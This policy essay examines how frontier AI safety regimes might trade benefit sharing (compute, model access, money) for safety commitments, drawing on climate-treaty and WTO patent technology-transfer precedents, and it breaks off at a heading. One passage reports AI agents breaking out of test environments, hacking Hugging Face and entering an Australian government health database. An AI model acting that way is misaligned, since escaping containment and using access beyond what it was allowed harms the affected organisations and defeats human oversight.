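# What climate and patent technology-transfer commitments teach about sharing the benefits of frontier AI

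## What would be shared, and what would be asked in return?

Since at least 2023, policy researchers have proposed versions of a bargain in which a country, usually a developing one, agrees to obey international rules on the most powerful AI systems. In return, the states and companies that build those systems give it computing time, cheaper access to the models, or money. A few companies build these systems, but someone could misuse a dangerous one from almost anywhere, so rules that cover only the builders' home countries leave gaps. Closing the gaps would make every country safer, but each could get most of that safety without contributing, and a government that hopes to have its own AI industry one day may see the rules mainly as a hindrance.

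Governments have struck similar bargains before. Since 1992 the climate treaties have promised developing countries technology and money. The patent agreement of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promised technology to the least developed countries (LDCs), which the United Nations lists as the poorest. Many governments that an AI bargain would have to win over have been receiving these promises for decades. Diplomats often group them as the Global South, a political label for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. These countries disagree about a good deal, and India and Chad, for example, are unlikely to want the same things from AI.

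### The rules

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a few companies build, mostly in the United States and China. Some definitions are wider. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation with headquarters in Beijing, also includes specialised models and the robots and agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) that developers build on frontier models. It sets no threshold of computing power. The definition affects who has to comply, because most developing countries have nobody to regulate under the narrow one, while the wide one covers a start-up in Lagos that builds an agent on a frontier model.

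A frontier AI safety regime is a set of international rules, with some way to check compliance, to prevent severe harm from frontier AI. None exists yet. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) singles out two harms that might justify one: a future model that guides an attacker through making a pathogen, and AI agents that their operators can no longer control.

The countries where frontier developers work would have the heaviest duties, but a country without such developers would also have many. It would have to write the regime's safety standards into its own law, so that they apply to any frontier system deployed there, including foreign ones. It would have to make the owners of large data centres report who uses the most compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI models) and let inspectors check. It would have to police the trade in AI chips, because limits on who can buy them fail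 if a third country resells them. It would also have to turn away developers seeking lighter rules, and so lose the investment they would bring. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft text for such a regime, adds duties to report evidence of dangerous AI development and to protect whistleblowers.

Safety standards place little burden on a country with no industry to regulate, though the burden grows as an industry does. Other requirements need staff and institutions from the first day. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries on data up to August 2026 and found that fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. A poor country might well need help to comply, on top of any reward for doing so.

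### Three things to share

Benefit sharing means deliberate efforts to spread AI's gains to other countries by sharing resources, access to systems or money. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) contrasts this with gains that spread through the market as companies sell their products abroad. The fullest list of options is in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. The report sorts the options by stage of production: the ingredients of AI systems, the systems themselves, and the money the systems earn.

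The ingredients for building AI are compute, data, skilled people and knowledge of how to train a model. Governments could pool computing power and allot time on it, much as states pooled resources for particle physics at the CERN laboratory, or a donor could pay a developer's cloud bill. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced an innovation lab for local entrepreneurs in Kenya as part of a $1 billion digital package. Sharing these ingredients comes closest to technology transfer, the passing on of equipment, designs, rights and know-how so that the recipient can use, adapt and maintain a technology. However, the ingredients work only in combination. Chips sit idle if a country lacks engineers to use them, and engineers tend to leave if they have no chips to work with. By one count from 2022, only a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India had stayed there.

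Access to finished systems demands less of the recipient. It can come through an app, an API (which lets other software send requests to a model that its owner keeps), or an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Sharing then mostly means making use cheaper. In January 2025 ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month everywhere, so a year's subscription came to at least 20 per cent of average annual income in low-income countries. Dennis and colleagues consider lower prices for poorer countries, which Netflix and Microsoft already offer, but they doubt that AI companies would cut prices by much. The companies may already have been selling below cost to win users, and customers in rich countries could disguise their location to get the lower price. Governments can also subsidise purchases, though the sums have been small. Between January 2020 and September 2023 the Export-Import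 Bank of the United States authorised nearly $8 million of financing for foreign buyers of American AI, about a tenth of the estimated computing cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4.

Money is the most flexible of the three, since the recipient can spend it on AI or on clinics. A government could tax AI profits and add the proceeds to its aid budget, or an international fund could buy shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends abroad. Some proposals would have the companies pledge in advance a share of any enormous future profits. Aid has a discouraging history. In 2023 only five of 31 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, gave more than the United Nations target of 0.7 per cent of national income.

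These options also reach different people. Cash can go straight to poor households, while computing time goes first to a country's programmers, and everyone else has to wait for what they build with it.

### Sharing as justice and sharing as inducement

Dennis and colleagues identify three motives behind calls for benefit sharing. The first is to speed up growth and development in poorer countries. The second is to support technological self-determination, meaning a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs, without undue outside control. They call these two motives altruistic and the third geopolitical. A state that hosts frontier developers may share to draw other countries into safety agreements, calm a race between developers, strengthen defences against cross-border cyberattacks or pandemics, or win allies and customers.

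Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) defend the altruistic motives on philosophical grounds in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*. They argue that everyone in the world has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing directly to create it. As a cautionary tale, they cite the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect the family business. Volvo, by contrast, let other manufacturers copy its three-point seat belt without royalties. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh base this moral claim on five arguments: human rights, beneficence, the luck of where a person is born, humanity's shared stock of knowledge, and injustice in the world economy. They accept that no single argument fully supports it. The argument from human rights, for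 instance, is strong for someone who lacks food or medicine but weakens once that person's basic needs are met.

On this view, a country's people have their claim however their government behaves. An inducement is different, because the giver must be able to withhold it. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on American strategy, treats benefits as half of a trade. The United States might give an ally monitored access to an unreleased model, and the ally would act at home to stop weaponised AI systems from spreading. The essay offers the Marshall Plan as a precedent, since this American aid helped to rebuild Western Europe after the Second World War and also secured allies and markets for the United States. Such an inducement is generally called a side payment, meaning money or another benefit that makes it worthwhile for a country to join an agreement.

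Whether sharing is a debt or a payment affects who gets what. On grounds of justice, the countries in greatest need would get the most. Side payments would go to the countries whose cooperation matters most, such as one that hosts large data centres or sits on a smuggling route for chips, and a hard-headed payer would offer no more than it had to. An LDC with neither could have the strongest claim to a share but the least bargaining power. A conditional offer could also offend a government that believes its people have a right to a share, because it will hear the offer as a request to pay for their own property. However, the aid figures suggest that generosity alone does not raise much money, and a payment that serves the payer's interests may be more reliable for as long as those interests last.

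*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) defines benefit sharing as the fair distribution of AI's gains "under conditions of safety". Its pillars include preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities, along with redistribution and technology transfer.

Benefits of this kind may not secure every commitment. *Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes benefit-sharing from "power-sharing", which means handing over technology or decision rights that change the balance of power between giver and receiver. If the United States wanted China to stop its most advanced AI development, money and model access would probably not be enough, because China would fear ending up with nothing if the Americans broke their word. Most developing countries have no such programme to give up, so they would probably agree in return for less.

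### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe makes the clearest proposal to trade benefits for safety commitments, under a title that echoes "Atoms for Peace", Eisenhower's 1953 speech on sharing civilian nuclear technology. O'Keefe proposes that the United States and its democratic allies start a club and open it to most states willing to make three commitments. First, members would regulate frontier AI at home against catastrophic risks, and monitor the largest users of cloud computing to learn who was building frontier AI. Second, the members that stood to gain most from AI would pay for programmes to spread the benefits, especially to members in the Global South. Third, all members would work together to keep outsiders from building high-risk systems, by controlling exports of chips and, in time, of large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of dangerous models.

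The commitments depend on one another. Benefits would compensate members for the cost of regulation, and export controls would stop non-members from undercutting the rules. An international body would issue the standards, each country would put them into national law, and inspectors and other members would check compliance. A country that broke the rules could be expelled, which would cut off its supply of frontier chips and software.

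O'Keefe leaves the content of the benefits open, arguing that countries' needs differ and that recipients should take the lead in saying what would attract them. The options include subsidised access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, training for local institutions, and cash. The one firm constraint is that a defecting member must not keep the means to build what the agreement forbids, as it could if it had received chips and model weights. This favours benefits the giver can withdraw, such as cloud access, but it leaves countries that rely on them vulnerable to losing them.

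The scheme works only while the club can shut others out. In 2024 the United States and its allies accounted for more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain, and the Taiwanese company TSMC made 90 per cent of advanced AI chips. O'Keefe concedes that if China built an independent chip industry, the scheme would be much weaker unless China joined it. China's looser offers of technology already give developing countries an alternative.

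Expulsion would also be an uneven penalty, because it threatens countries that buy their chips but hardly affects those that make them. A poor member that fell short on inspections could lose its access, while a rich member that fell short on sharing benefits would lose very little. Dennis and colleagues note that the offer could also become a form of pressure if a frontier state put new controls on technology that buyers would otherwise have obtained through ordinary trade, then eased those controls for countries that sign.

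### The climate and patent models

O'Keefe borrows from nuclear arms control, but others have turned to climate and trade. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), prepared by a mostly Chinese group of experts with a co-lead from Cambridge, proposes a framework centred on the United Nations and pairs each of its mechanisms with an international precedent. It cites the technology-transfer provisions in the WTO's patent agreement as the precedent for transferring compute, algorithms, data and applications to developing countries. It cites the UN climate convention for equal participation and for giving countries different duties according to their means. Its precedent for funding is the Global Environment Facility, which pays the agreed incremental cost of environmental projects in developing countries, meaning the extra cost of meeting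 a treaty's aims, calculated by agreed rules.

The framework's table of precedents names these provisions but does not describe what they delivered. According to the framework, technology sharing should let developing countries "leapfrog" in technological capacity. The patent agreement's transfer provisions have applied to rich countries for three decades, so there is a record to compare with that expectation.

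The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), adopted in 1992, commits nearly every state to limiting dangerous climate change, on the principle that all countries share the responsibility and richer ones carry more of it. Its wealthiest members agreed to promote and help finance the transfer of climate-friendly technology. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, which builds on the convention, each country sets its own emissions target and renews it every five years, and developed countries agreed to support developing ones.

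The Green Climate Fund, which the convention's members agreed to create in 2010, pays for projects that cut emissions in developing countries or help them adapt to climate change. Its money comes from voluntary contributions, mostly from rich governments. Accredited banks, agencies and national institutions run the projects.

The Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS) took effect when the WTO was founded in 1995. It sets minimum standards for protecting patents, copyright and other intellectual property, including a patent term of at least 20 years, and allows LDCs extra time to comply. One article obliges developed countries to give their companies and institutions incentives to transfer technology to LDCs.

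### Terms for judging a promise

Lawyers distinguish an obligation of conduct, which is a duty to take steps toward an outcome, from an obligation of result, which is a duty to achieve it. A doctor owes a patient careful treatment, while a builder owes a client a finished house. The draft treaty on a compute cap places an obligation of conduct on each state in its article on benefits, which requires states to "collaborate in good-faith" on measures to distribute AI's benefits globally. A state could attend every meeting, share nothing, and argue that it had complied. A promise of ten million hours of computing time by a fixed date would be an obligation of result, and compliance could be checked by counting the hours. Safety duties tend to be similarly easy to check, since a data centre either admits inspectors or does not. A developing country could therefore have to meet definite safety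 requirements in return for only a promise of effort on sharing benefits.

Additionality is whether a commitment led to anything that would not have happened without it. People in more than 150 countries downloaded open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 2 without any treaty. If a company pledges to release a model that it was going to release anyway, the pledge adds nothing. Easing an export control also adds nothing if the government introduced the control to have something to trade.

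Conditionality means making a benefit depend on the recipient meeting set terms. A safety bargain needs such terms, such as ending a country's cloud credits if it bars inspectors. But conditions can also serve the giver's commercial interests. Dennis and colleagues describe a deal that restricts a country from developing competing models and another that ties it to the provider's own cloud service. Terms like these do nothing for safety, and they leave the country less able to build anything of its own.

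Absorptive capacity means the skills, firms, institutions and infrastructure that a country needs to use a technology. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 37 per cent of people were online in 2023, and one study of the region found that 47 per cent of urban residents had internet access, compared with 12 per cent of rural residents. A free subscription to the best AI model would reach few farmers there until somebody paid for masts, electricity and phones. Dennis and colleagues suggest that frontier states could begin with that digital infrastructure now, because it carries few security risks and most other forms of sharing depend on it.

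## What do developing countries want from AI rules, and what leverage do they have?

In September 2026, 128 of the 194 statements by national leaders and ministers in the United Nations General Assembly's yearly debate mentioned AI. Four years earlier, only five delegations had raised it. The figures come from an account of the week by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

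On 23 September France convened the UN Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including a loss of human control. A panel of scientists that advises the UN had just described how a swarm of AI agents from the American company OpenAI broke out of its test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government database of health statistics.

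### Voice, access and protection

Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the Council that poorer states must not end up as "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". Wagner also objected to countries receiving standards they had little part in writing, as Reuters reported in Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). The minister was asking for a say in the rules and for access that goes beyond buying other countries' products. Other speakers asked for protection from harm.

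UN leaders have supported developing countries' demand for a voice. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, likened AI to climate change and said these countries should have an equal voice on both. Khalilur Rahman, the Bangladeshi foreign minister who chaired the General Assembly debate, asked who designs the technology, who benefits from it, who bears its risks and who answers for the damage.

The demand for access comes from a fear of being left behind, which the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, had already noticed among developing countries at a Council debate on AI in September 2025. According to the World Bank, AI could give these countries a century's worth of development in a decade if they close their gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. The International Monetary Fund's estimate is much smaller. It projects that AI could add about 4 per cent to Sub-Saharan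 Africa's economy over ten years, and only under the right conditions. Both institutions make the gains conditional on things that AI companies don't sell.

On protection, Liberia's ambassador, Lewis G. Brown II, warned the Council that the cost of hesitating now could become "tomorrow's catastrophe" (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). Poor countries have particular reasons to worry. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026), an essay for the Toda Peace Institute, Jordan Ryan points to health systems that could not absorb a sudden wave of patients, infrastructure with weak cyber defences, and economies that rely on a few digital platforms. An American company's agent also got into the records of Australia, another country without a frontier developer.

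A single offer is unlikely to satisfy all of these demands. An aid budget or a company can supply access. Giving developing countries a voice requires rich states to give up some control over the text of the rules, and probably some speed. Protecting them requires rules for developers in the United States and China, which no developing country can impose. A treaty that offered computing time in exchange for safety compliance would meet the demand for access but might not address Wagner's complaint about standards.

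The demand for protection also complicates the case for side payments. A government that fears an AI-assisted epidemic has a reason to want the rules even if nobody pays it, and a frontier state could argue that it already contributes by restraining its own companies. The United States cannot make that argument for now, because its government opposes such restraint.

The experts and company heads who addressed the Council spoke mostly about protection. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting system, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for common standards to measure what models can do. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, came closest to the developing countries' concerns. He said the greatest risk was the "asymmetry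 of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and everyone else. Delangue, whose company's business is open-source tools, called for more of them as a remedy.

### What China, India and the UN offer

China has made the most organised offer. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Ten are African and 12 are Asian (TNW, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026), and the others include Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and Russia. Another eight governments signed at the end of July, including Vietnam, Tanzania, Togo and Iran (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November there were 38 founding members, and China had become the first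 to ratify the agreement (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026).

The organisation's stated aims are to widen access to AI technologies and services, expand cooperation, and promote safe, ethical and trustworthy AI. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a summary by the RCC, a regional communications body of former Soviet states, lists the organisation's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making different systems work together and supporting open-source software. These plans mostly address the demand for access, but they also offer some voice, since founding members can expect to be present when the organisation discusses standards. Neither the ministry's account nor the RCC's mentions a budget or any quantity of technology that a member must supply. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China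 presents itself as "speaking up for developing countries who are being left behind". Signing probably required little of those countries, and nothing in the published aims stops a member from buying American systems as well.

China and Zambia also co-chair a group of UN members on AI capacity-building. In two years the group has held four open meetings and three workshops in China, which together drew nearly 200 national representatives, according to CCPIT, a Chinese trade promotion body. If most of them came for the workshops, each workshop had about 65 people. That is useful to the officials who went but very small compared with the needs the World Bank describes.

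The UN has its own scheme, in which China is also involved. In Geneva on 5 July, representatives of 19 countries and organisations launched a UN-sponsored network of AI training centres, which a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai helped to coordinate. The network plans to offer training programmes, open computing infrastructure and knowledge sharing, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva*, which gives no figures for funding or computing hardware.

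India sought a wider group of supporters with a less demanding text. Common Dreams reported that at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, India's information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said there was "huge consensus" on the summit's declaration and hoped more than 80 countries would endorse it. Such a declaration creates no legal duties, which makes it easy for governments to endorse but also means a developing country could not use it to demand anything.

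### What the United States offers

At the same summit, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said that the administration would "totally reject global governance of AI". American officials have held this position for over a year. In September 2025, Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. A year later he softened the wording a little, accepting dialogue on AI but saying it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". That same week, Trump called concern about AI risks a "hoax".

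Kratsios also told the Council that the United States wanted its allies and partners "to share in the benefits of this technology". In practice this sharing consists largely of exports. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* explains that an executive order of July 2025 aims for worldwide adoption of American AI technologies, standards and governance models. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an American under secretary of state, made the case for this policy at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led economic partnership. According to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), he urged countries to seek "innovation sovereignty", the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, rather than try to build every layer of the technology at home. A Congolese minister might reply that a country with few laboratories and little electricity would remain a customer under this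 plan.

Neither the American nor the Chinese offer requires the recipient to regulate frontier AI against catastrophic risk or to let inspectors into its data centres. The United States does attach security conditions to chip exports, but these are mainly meant to keep the chips away from China. They protect an American lead and do not make any model safer. A regime that offered benefits in return for safety duties would therefore have to compete with two suppliers that require no such duties, and one of them would normally be expected to pay for the regime.

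There may be other sponsors. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that Britain would put control of AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global standards. The G20 includes Brazil, India, Indonesia, South Africa and the African Union. Most developing countries would have to rely on one of these members to speak for them.

### Amodei's coalition and its critics

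Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed a more explicit bargain in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026. The essay calls for a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chip-making equipment with one another, deny both to adversaries, and coordinate their rules on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and over time admit other countries that were ready to meet its standards "in exchange for the enormous benefits of membership". Staying outside would become less and less attractive. This is close to the club that O'Keefe proposed in *Chips for Peace*, though Amodei also wants members to use AI to defend one another militarily.

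Amodei's passage on sharing AI's benefits is three sentences long. He writes that trade and regulatory policy can spread AI's economic gains faster within the coalition, and that coordination "could help bring the benefits of AI to developing countries". His only example is that drugs developed with AI could pass through testing sooner if members aligned their approval rules. He does not say how much would be paid, by whom or when. O'Keefe at least made paying for benefits one of the three commitments of membership.

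The conditions are more definite. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties, such as limits on autonomous weapons and bulk surveillance. There are good reasons for these conditions, but they go well beyond preventing a catastrophe, and several of the governments that signed in Shanghai would have trouble meeting them. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the chip controls, which hold back its Chinese competitors.

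Ryan's main complaint is that the developing world appears in the essay only once, as a recipient of benefits that the coalition might choose to distribute. Ryan also questions whether such a coalition would work, because inspectors would need access to risky sites outside it and countries are more likely to obey rules they helped to write. The nuclear treaties, Ryan notes, admitted rivals as well as friends. Ryan proposes a General Assembly process on verification, a certifying body with wider authority than any one coalition could claim, and a central role in setting standards for the states most exposed to biological and cyber risk. Ryan admits that verification is hard. Talks on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, after ten years of work, when the United States rejected the draft.

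The charge is fair to the passage on benefits, but Amodei's test for early membership is democracy, not wealth, so India, Brazil or Ghana might qualify from the start. He also hopes that the whole world will eventually join. But he does not explain how a country that joined later could change standards that others had already agreed on, which was Wagner's complaint at the Council.

Ryan's point about verification is strong for countries that host large data centres or trade in chips. It is weaker for the rest, because a coalition that controls the chip supply can learn a good deal about where large clusters are without help from countries that have none. The legitimacy argument applies to every country, but it is a prediction about how governments will behave, and Ryan offers little evidence for it beyond the nuclear precedent.

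By September, Anthropic chief Amodei was making a less exclusive proposal. At the Security Council, he called for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways to verify commitments and common tests for dangerous models. Such a ban would not require an exclusive group of countries, and a developing country that wants protection could sign it without being paid.

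### Whose consent does a regime need?

No safety regime can work without the United States and China, where most frontier developers are. The two governments can also act without anyone else, and in September they reached a narrow deal on AI incidents. The next most important are the countries that make chips and chip-making equipment, chiefly Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. A share of AI's benefits is unlikely to persuade any of these countries to sign, since they already have a large one.

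Among developing countries, consent matters most where a government controls something that a developer, a smuggler or an inspector would need.

| What a country controls | Examples | What it could do | What limits its leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre sites | Gulf states, Malaysia, India, Brazil | Admit or refuse inspectors; approve or block construction | The best chips come from American suppliers, and the US government can refuse a licence |
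| Energy | Gulf states; Paraguay, with surplus hydropower | Offer or withhold cheap electricity | Developers can usually find another site |
| Chip routes | Singapore, Malaysia, United Arab Emirates | Check or ignore the re-export of chips | Smugglers can move, and suppliers can cut off a careless hub |
| Minerals | Democratic Republic of Congo, Indonesia, Chile | Restrict exports | Most of the output goes to other industries |
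| Talent | India | Train engineers and try to keep them | Engineers decide for themselves where to work |
| UN votes | Every member; Africa has 54 of 193 | Create UN bodies and support or oppose resolutions | General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and five countries can veto Council action |

Countries that host data centres have the strongest position, especially if they have spare energy. The United Arab Emirates has both, and in 2026 the United States relaxed its curbs on AI chips for the country after Emirati support in the conflict with Iran, according to a headline in MITSMR Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). This shows that a well-placed country can obtain scarce hardware, but the UAE did so in return for wartime support. A safety regime would have to offer it something it could not get by being a useful ally.

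The Democratic Republic of Congo mines more cobalt than any other country, but this gives it little leverage over AI companies. Most cobalt goes into batteries, and Chinese companies refine most of the Congolese supply. An export ban would hurt electric car makers long before it slowed an AI laboratory. The country also produces much of the world's tantalum, a metal used in the small capacitors that regulate current on circuit boards. Electronics makers need only small amounts, and they can look for other sources if the price rises far enough.

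India has more leverage through its domestic market than through its engineers. They are a large share of the world's AI talent, but the government cannot withhold their labor. With hundreds of millions of internet users, India could require a safety certificate for any model sold there, and a company might well comply to keep those customers. Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria have the same kind of leverage on a smaller scale. A regional bloc could gain it if its members all adopted the same rule.

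Developing countries hold a majority in the UN General Assembly, which established the scientific panel that described the Hugging Face attack, and they can use their votes to shape such bodies. But Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation on conflict, said the UN was "not in the driver's seat" on AI, although it had not left the car (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Developing countries' votes matter more to a country that wants international support than to one that dismisses global governance. China evidently values them, since it has spent two years gathering signatures and holding workshops.

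The rivalry between China and the United States may be the best leverage many small countries have, because each supplier has a reason to match the other's terms. It helps them get better prices or more training, but gives them little influence over safety rules, which neither supplier is asking them to accept.

Most of the least developed countries have very little leverage over frontier AI. If a country has no large data centre, no transit trade in chips and no mineral that chip makers depend on, its refusal to sign would weaken the regime only slightly today. The case for including such a country rests on its exposure to harm and its people's moral claim to a share of the benefits. These countries could gain leverage if developers learn to run dangerous models on modest hardware, because the regime would then need working police and regulators almost everywhere. A government that expects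 this has some reason to ask for help early, while the rules are still being negotiated.

### Do markets and open models already do the job?

Some people would object that developing countries don't need a benefit-sharing treaty, because anyone with an internet connection and enough computing power can already download and run an open-weight model. CNIPA's *China Calls for Stronger Intl Cooperation on AI* reports that China's open-source communities support over 20 million developers and have produced more than 170,000 models that handle several kinds of data. At a UN dialogue on AI in July 2026, Chinese officials described these cheap models as a public good that could narrow inequality between countries, while the American side argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs. If both are right, a poor country should download the models it needs instead of signing a benefit-sharing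 deal.

The objection is right that the price of models has fallen towards zero for anyone able to run an open one, but that is much weaker evidence that people in poor countries use them. The Chinese figure of 20 million developers is a worldwide total and does not show how many work in poor countries. Most people in Sub-Saharan Africa were still offline in 2023, and a free model does not help them. The World Bank's condition about electricity, connectivity and skills applies equally to Chinese and American models.

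Subscription access to AI models can also be unreliable. In June 2026 two of the most capable American models went offline worldwide for 18 days because of the American government (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). A clinic in Ghana that had built its records system on one of them would have had no say in the decision and no way to appeal it. A downloaded open-weight model would have kept working, which is an argument for open models over subscriptions. But large open models need expensive chips to run, and a developer that published its last model has no duty to publish the next.

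Markets also do not meet two of the three demands. A subscription does not give the Congolese government a part in writing standards or protect Liberia from a pathogen designed elsewhere. Open models may make protection harder, because nobody can recall a dangerous one after release.

The objection does weaken one kind of bargain. A government that can download a good model for free has little reason to admit inspectors in return for a cheaper subscription to a somewhat better one. It might admit them in return for things it cannot download, such as chips, a reliable power supply, trained engineers or early warning of cyberattacks. It might also value a guarantee that a service will keep running during a political dispute. After June 2026 an American company cannot credibly give that guarantee alone, because its government may decide whether the service continues.

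## What did the climate treaties promise on technology, and what arrived?

Developed countries made their main promise on climate technology in Article 4.5 of the 1992 convention. They "shall take all practicable steps" to help environmentally sound technologies and know-how reach other countries, particularly developing ones. The word "shall" makes this a legal duty. The article uses three verbs for the help: "promote, facilitate and finance, as appropriate". *Implementing the Belém Technology Implementation Programme Through the Technology Executive Committee* (Yu, 2026) reports that developing countries have long complained that the duty remains largely unmet. Its publisher, the Third World Network, is an advocacy group based in Malaysia. Some rich governments would dispute the complaint but would struggle to disprove it, partly because the article provides no way to measure compliance.

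### The wording of Article 4.5

The governments promised to take "all practicable steps." This is an obligation of conduct, so they can comply even if no technology changes hands. The word "all" makes the promise strict, since a government that skips a feasible step is arguably in breach. But "practicable" removes most of that strictness, because nobody has the job of deciding which steps are practicable, and in practice each government judges its own efforts. It can decide that a grant is impracticable in a year of budget cuts, or that it cannot hand over a turbine design that belongs to a private company.

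A government can promote technology transfer with a trade fair and facilitate it with a quicker export licence, but financing it takes money from the budget. The drafters joined the three verbs with "and", which suggests that all three are required, but put "as appropriate" straight after "finance". A government can therefore treat financing as optional, or read the phrase as weakening all three obligations.

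The article covers "the transfer of, or access to" technology, and access is much weaker than transfer. A Kenyan power company that buys a Danish turbine at the list price has access to it, even if only Danish engineers can repair it. Because of the word "or", a rich country can count ordinary exports towards its duty. A similar clause in an AI agreement would let a country with frontier AI count paid subscriptions.

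The article also states that the purpose of the transfer is to enable developing countries to implement the convention. In 1992 the convention required little of them beyond reporting their emissions and running programmes on climate change, so a lawyer could argue that few of them needed a solar factory to comply.

Under the article's second sentence, developed countries "shall support" the growth of developing countries' own capacities and technologies. This obligation has no qualifiers, but it sets no amount of support, so either a two-day workshop or twenty years of funding for an engineering school would count.

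Finally, the duty falls on a list of countries that were mostly members of the OECD in 1992, and China is not on it. The list doesn't assign each country a share of the work, so when too little technology arrives, no single country has failed. The article also names no technologies, amounts or dates. The same governments were more definite in Article 4.3, where they agreed to pay the "agreed full costs" of the reports that developing countries must write, because an official can add up those costs and bill for them.

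### Article 4.7 and the Paris Agreement

Under Article 4.7, how far developing countries carry out their commitments "will depend on the effective implementation by developed country Parties" of their own commitments on money and technology. Li (2026), in *Transparency Without Results*, reads this as making poor countries' duties legally conditional on rich countries' support. Li wrote the report for the South Centre, a Geneva research organisation whose member states are developing countries.

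The clause can also be read more weakly, with "will depend" as a forecast that a country without money for solar plants will build fewer of them. Nobody has the authority to declare that the condition has failed, and the clause does not settle how much less a developing country may do if it has. On either reading, a government that falls short has a respectable excuse, and many have since used their climate pledges to offer deeper cuts if support arrives.

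Such a clause would do more damage in a frontier AI safety regime. If a country stopped inspecting its data centres because promised computing time had not arrived, everyone would be less safe, including the countries that had contributed their share. Negotiators would probably want to penalise late donors without interrupting inspections.

In Article 10 of the Paris Agreement, governments share a long-term vision of "fully realizing technology development and transfer", and all of them, developed and developing, must strengthen their cooperation on it. Article 10.6 comes closest to a promise of resources. Under it, support "shall be provided" to developing countries, but the text doesn't name who must provide it. Li reads the article as preserving developed countries' responsibilities, and the agreement's separate finance article, which does name those countries, supports that reading. Still,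 the technology duty is vaguer than it was in 1992. The duty to report became more definite, because Article 13.9 explicitly requires developed countries to report on the support they give.

### Two decades of building institutions

Members of the convention meet every year at a conference of the parties, or COP, and much of the history of Article 4.5 consists of COP decisions to set up new ways to carry it out. At Marrakesh in 2001 they agreed on a technology transfer framework, which relied on technology needs assessments. In an assessment, a government ranks the technologies it wants for cutting emissions or adapting to climate change, identifies the obstacles, and usually writes a plan of action. This was sensible, since donors would otherwise offer whatever their own companies sold, but somebody still has to pay for the technologies on the list.

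In 2008, at Poznań in Poland, the COP set up a programme to help with this. The Global Environment Facility was to pay for more assessments and for pilot projects linked to them, and to publicise successful cases. The programme began with about $50 million for all developing countries.

Two years later in Cancún, governments created the Technology Mechanism, which has two parts. The Technology Executive Committee studies policy and makes recommendations, for instance on why projects fail to find funding, but it has no money to give out. The Climate Technology Centre and Network is supposed to do the practical work. The Centre is a small office that answers requests from developing countries, and the Network is a group of nearly 1,000 companies, research institutes and other bodies it can call on for expertise. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) has run the Centre since 2013,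 so governments waited 21 years after the promise for an office to which they could send requests.

### A request to the Climate Technology Centre

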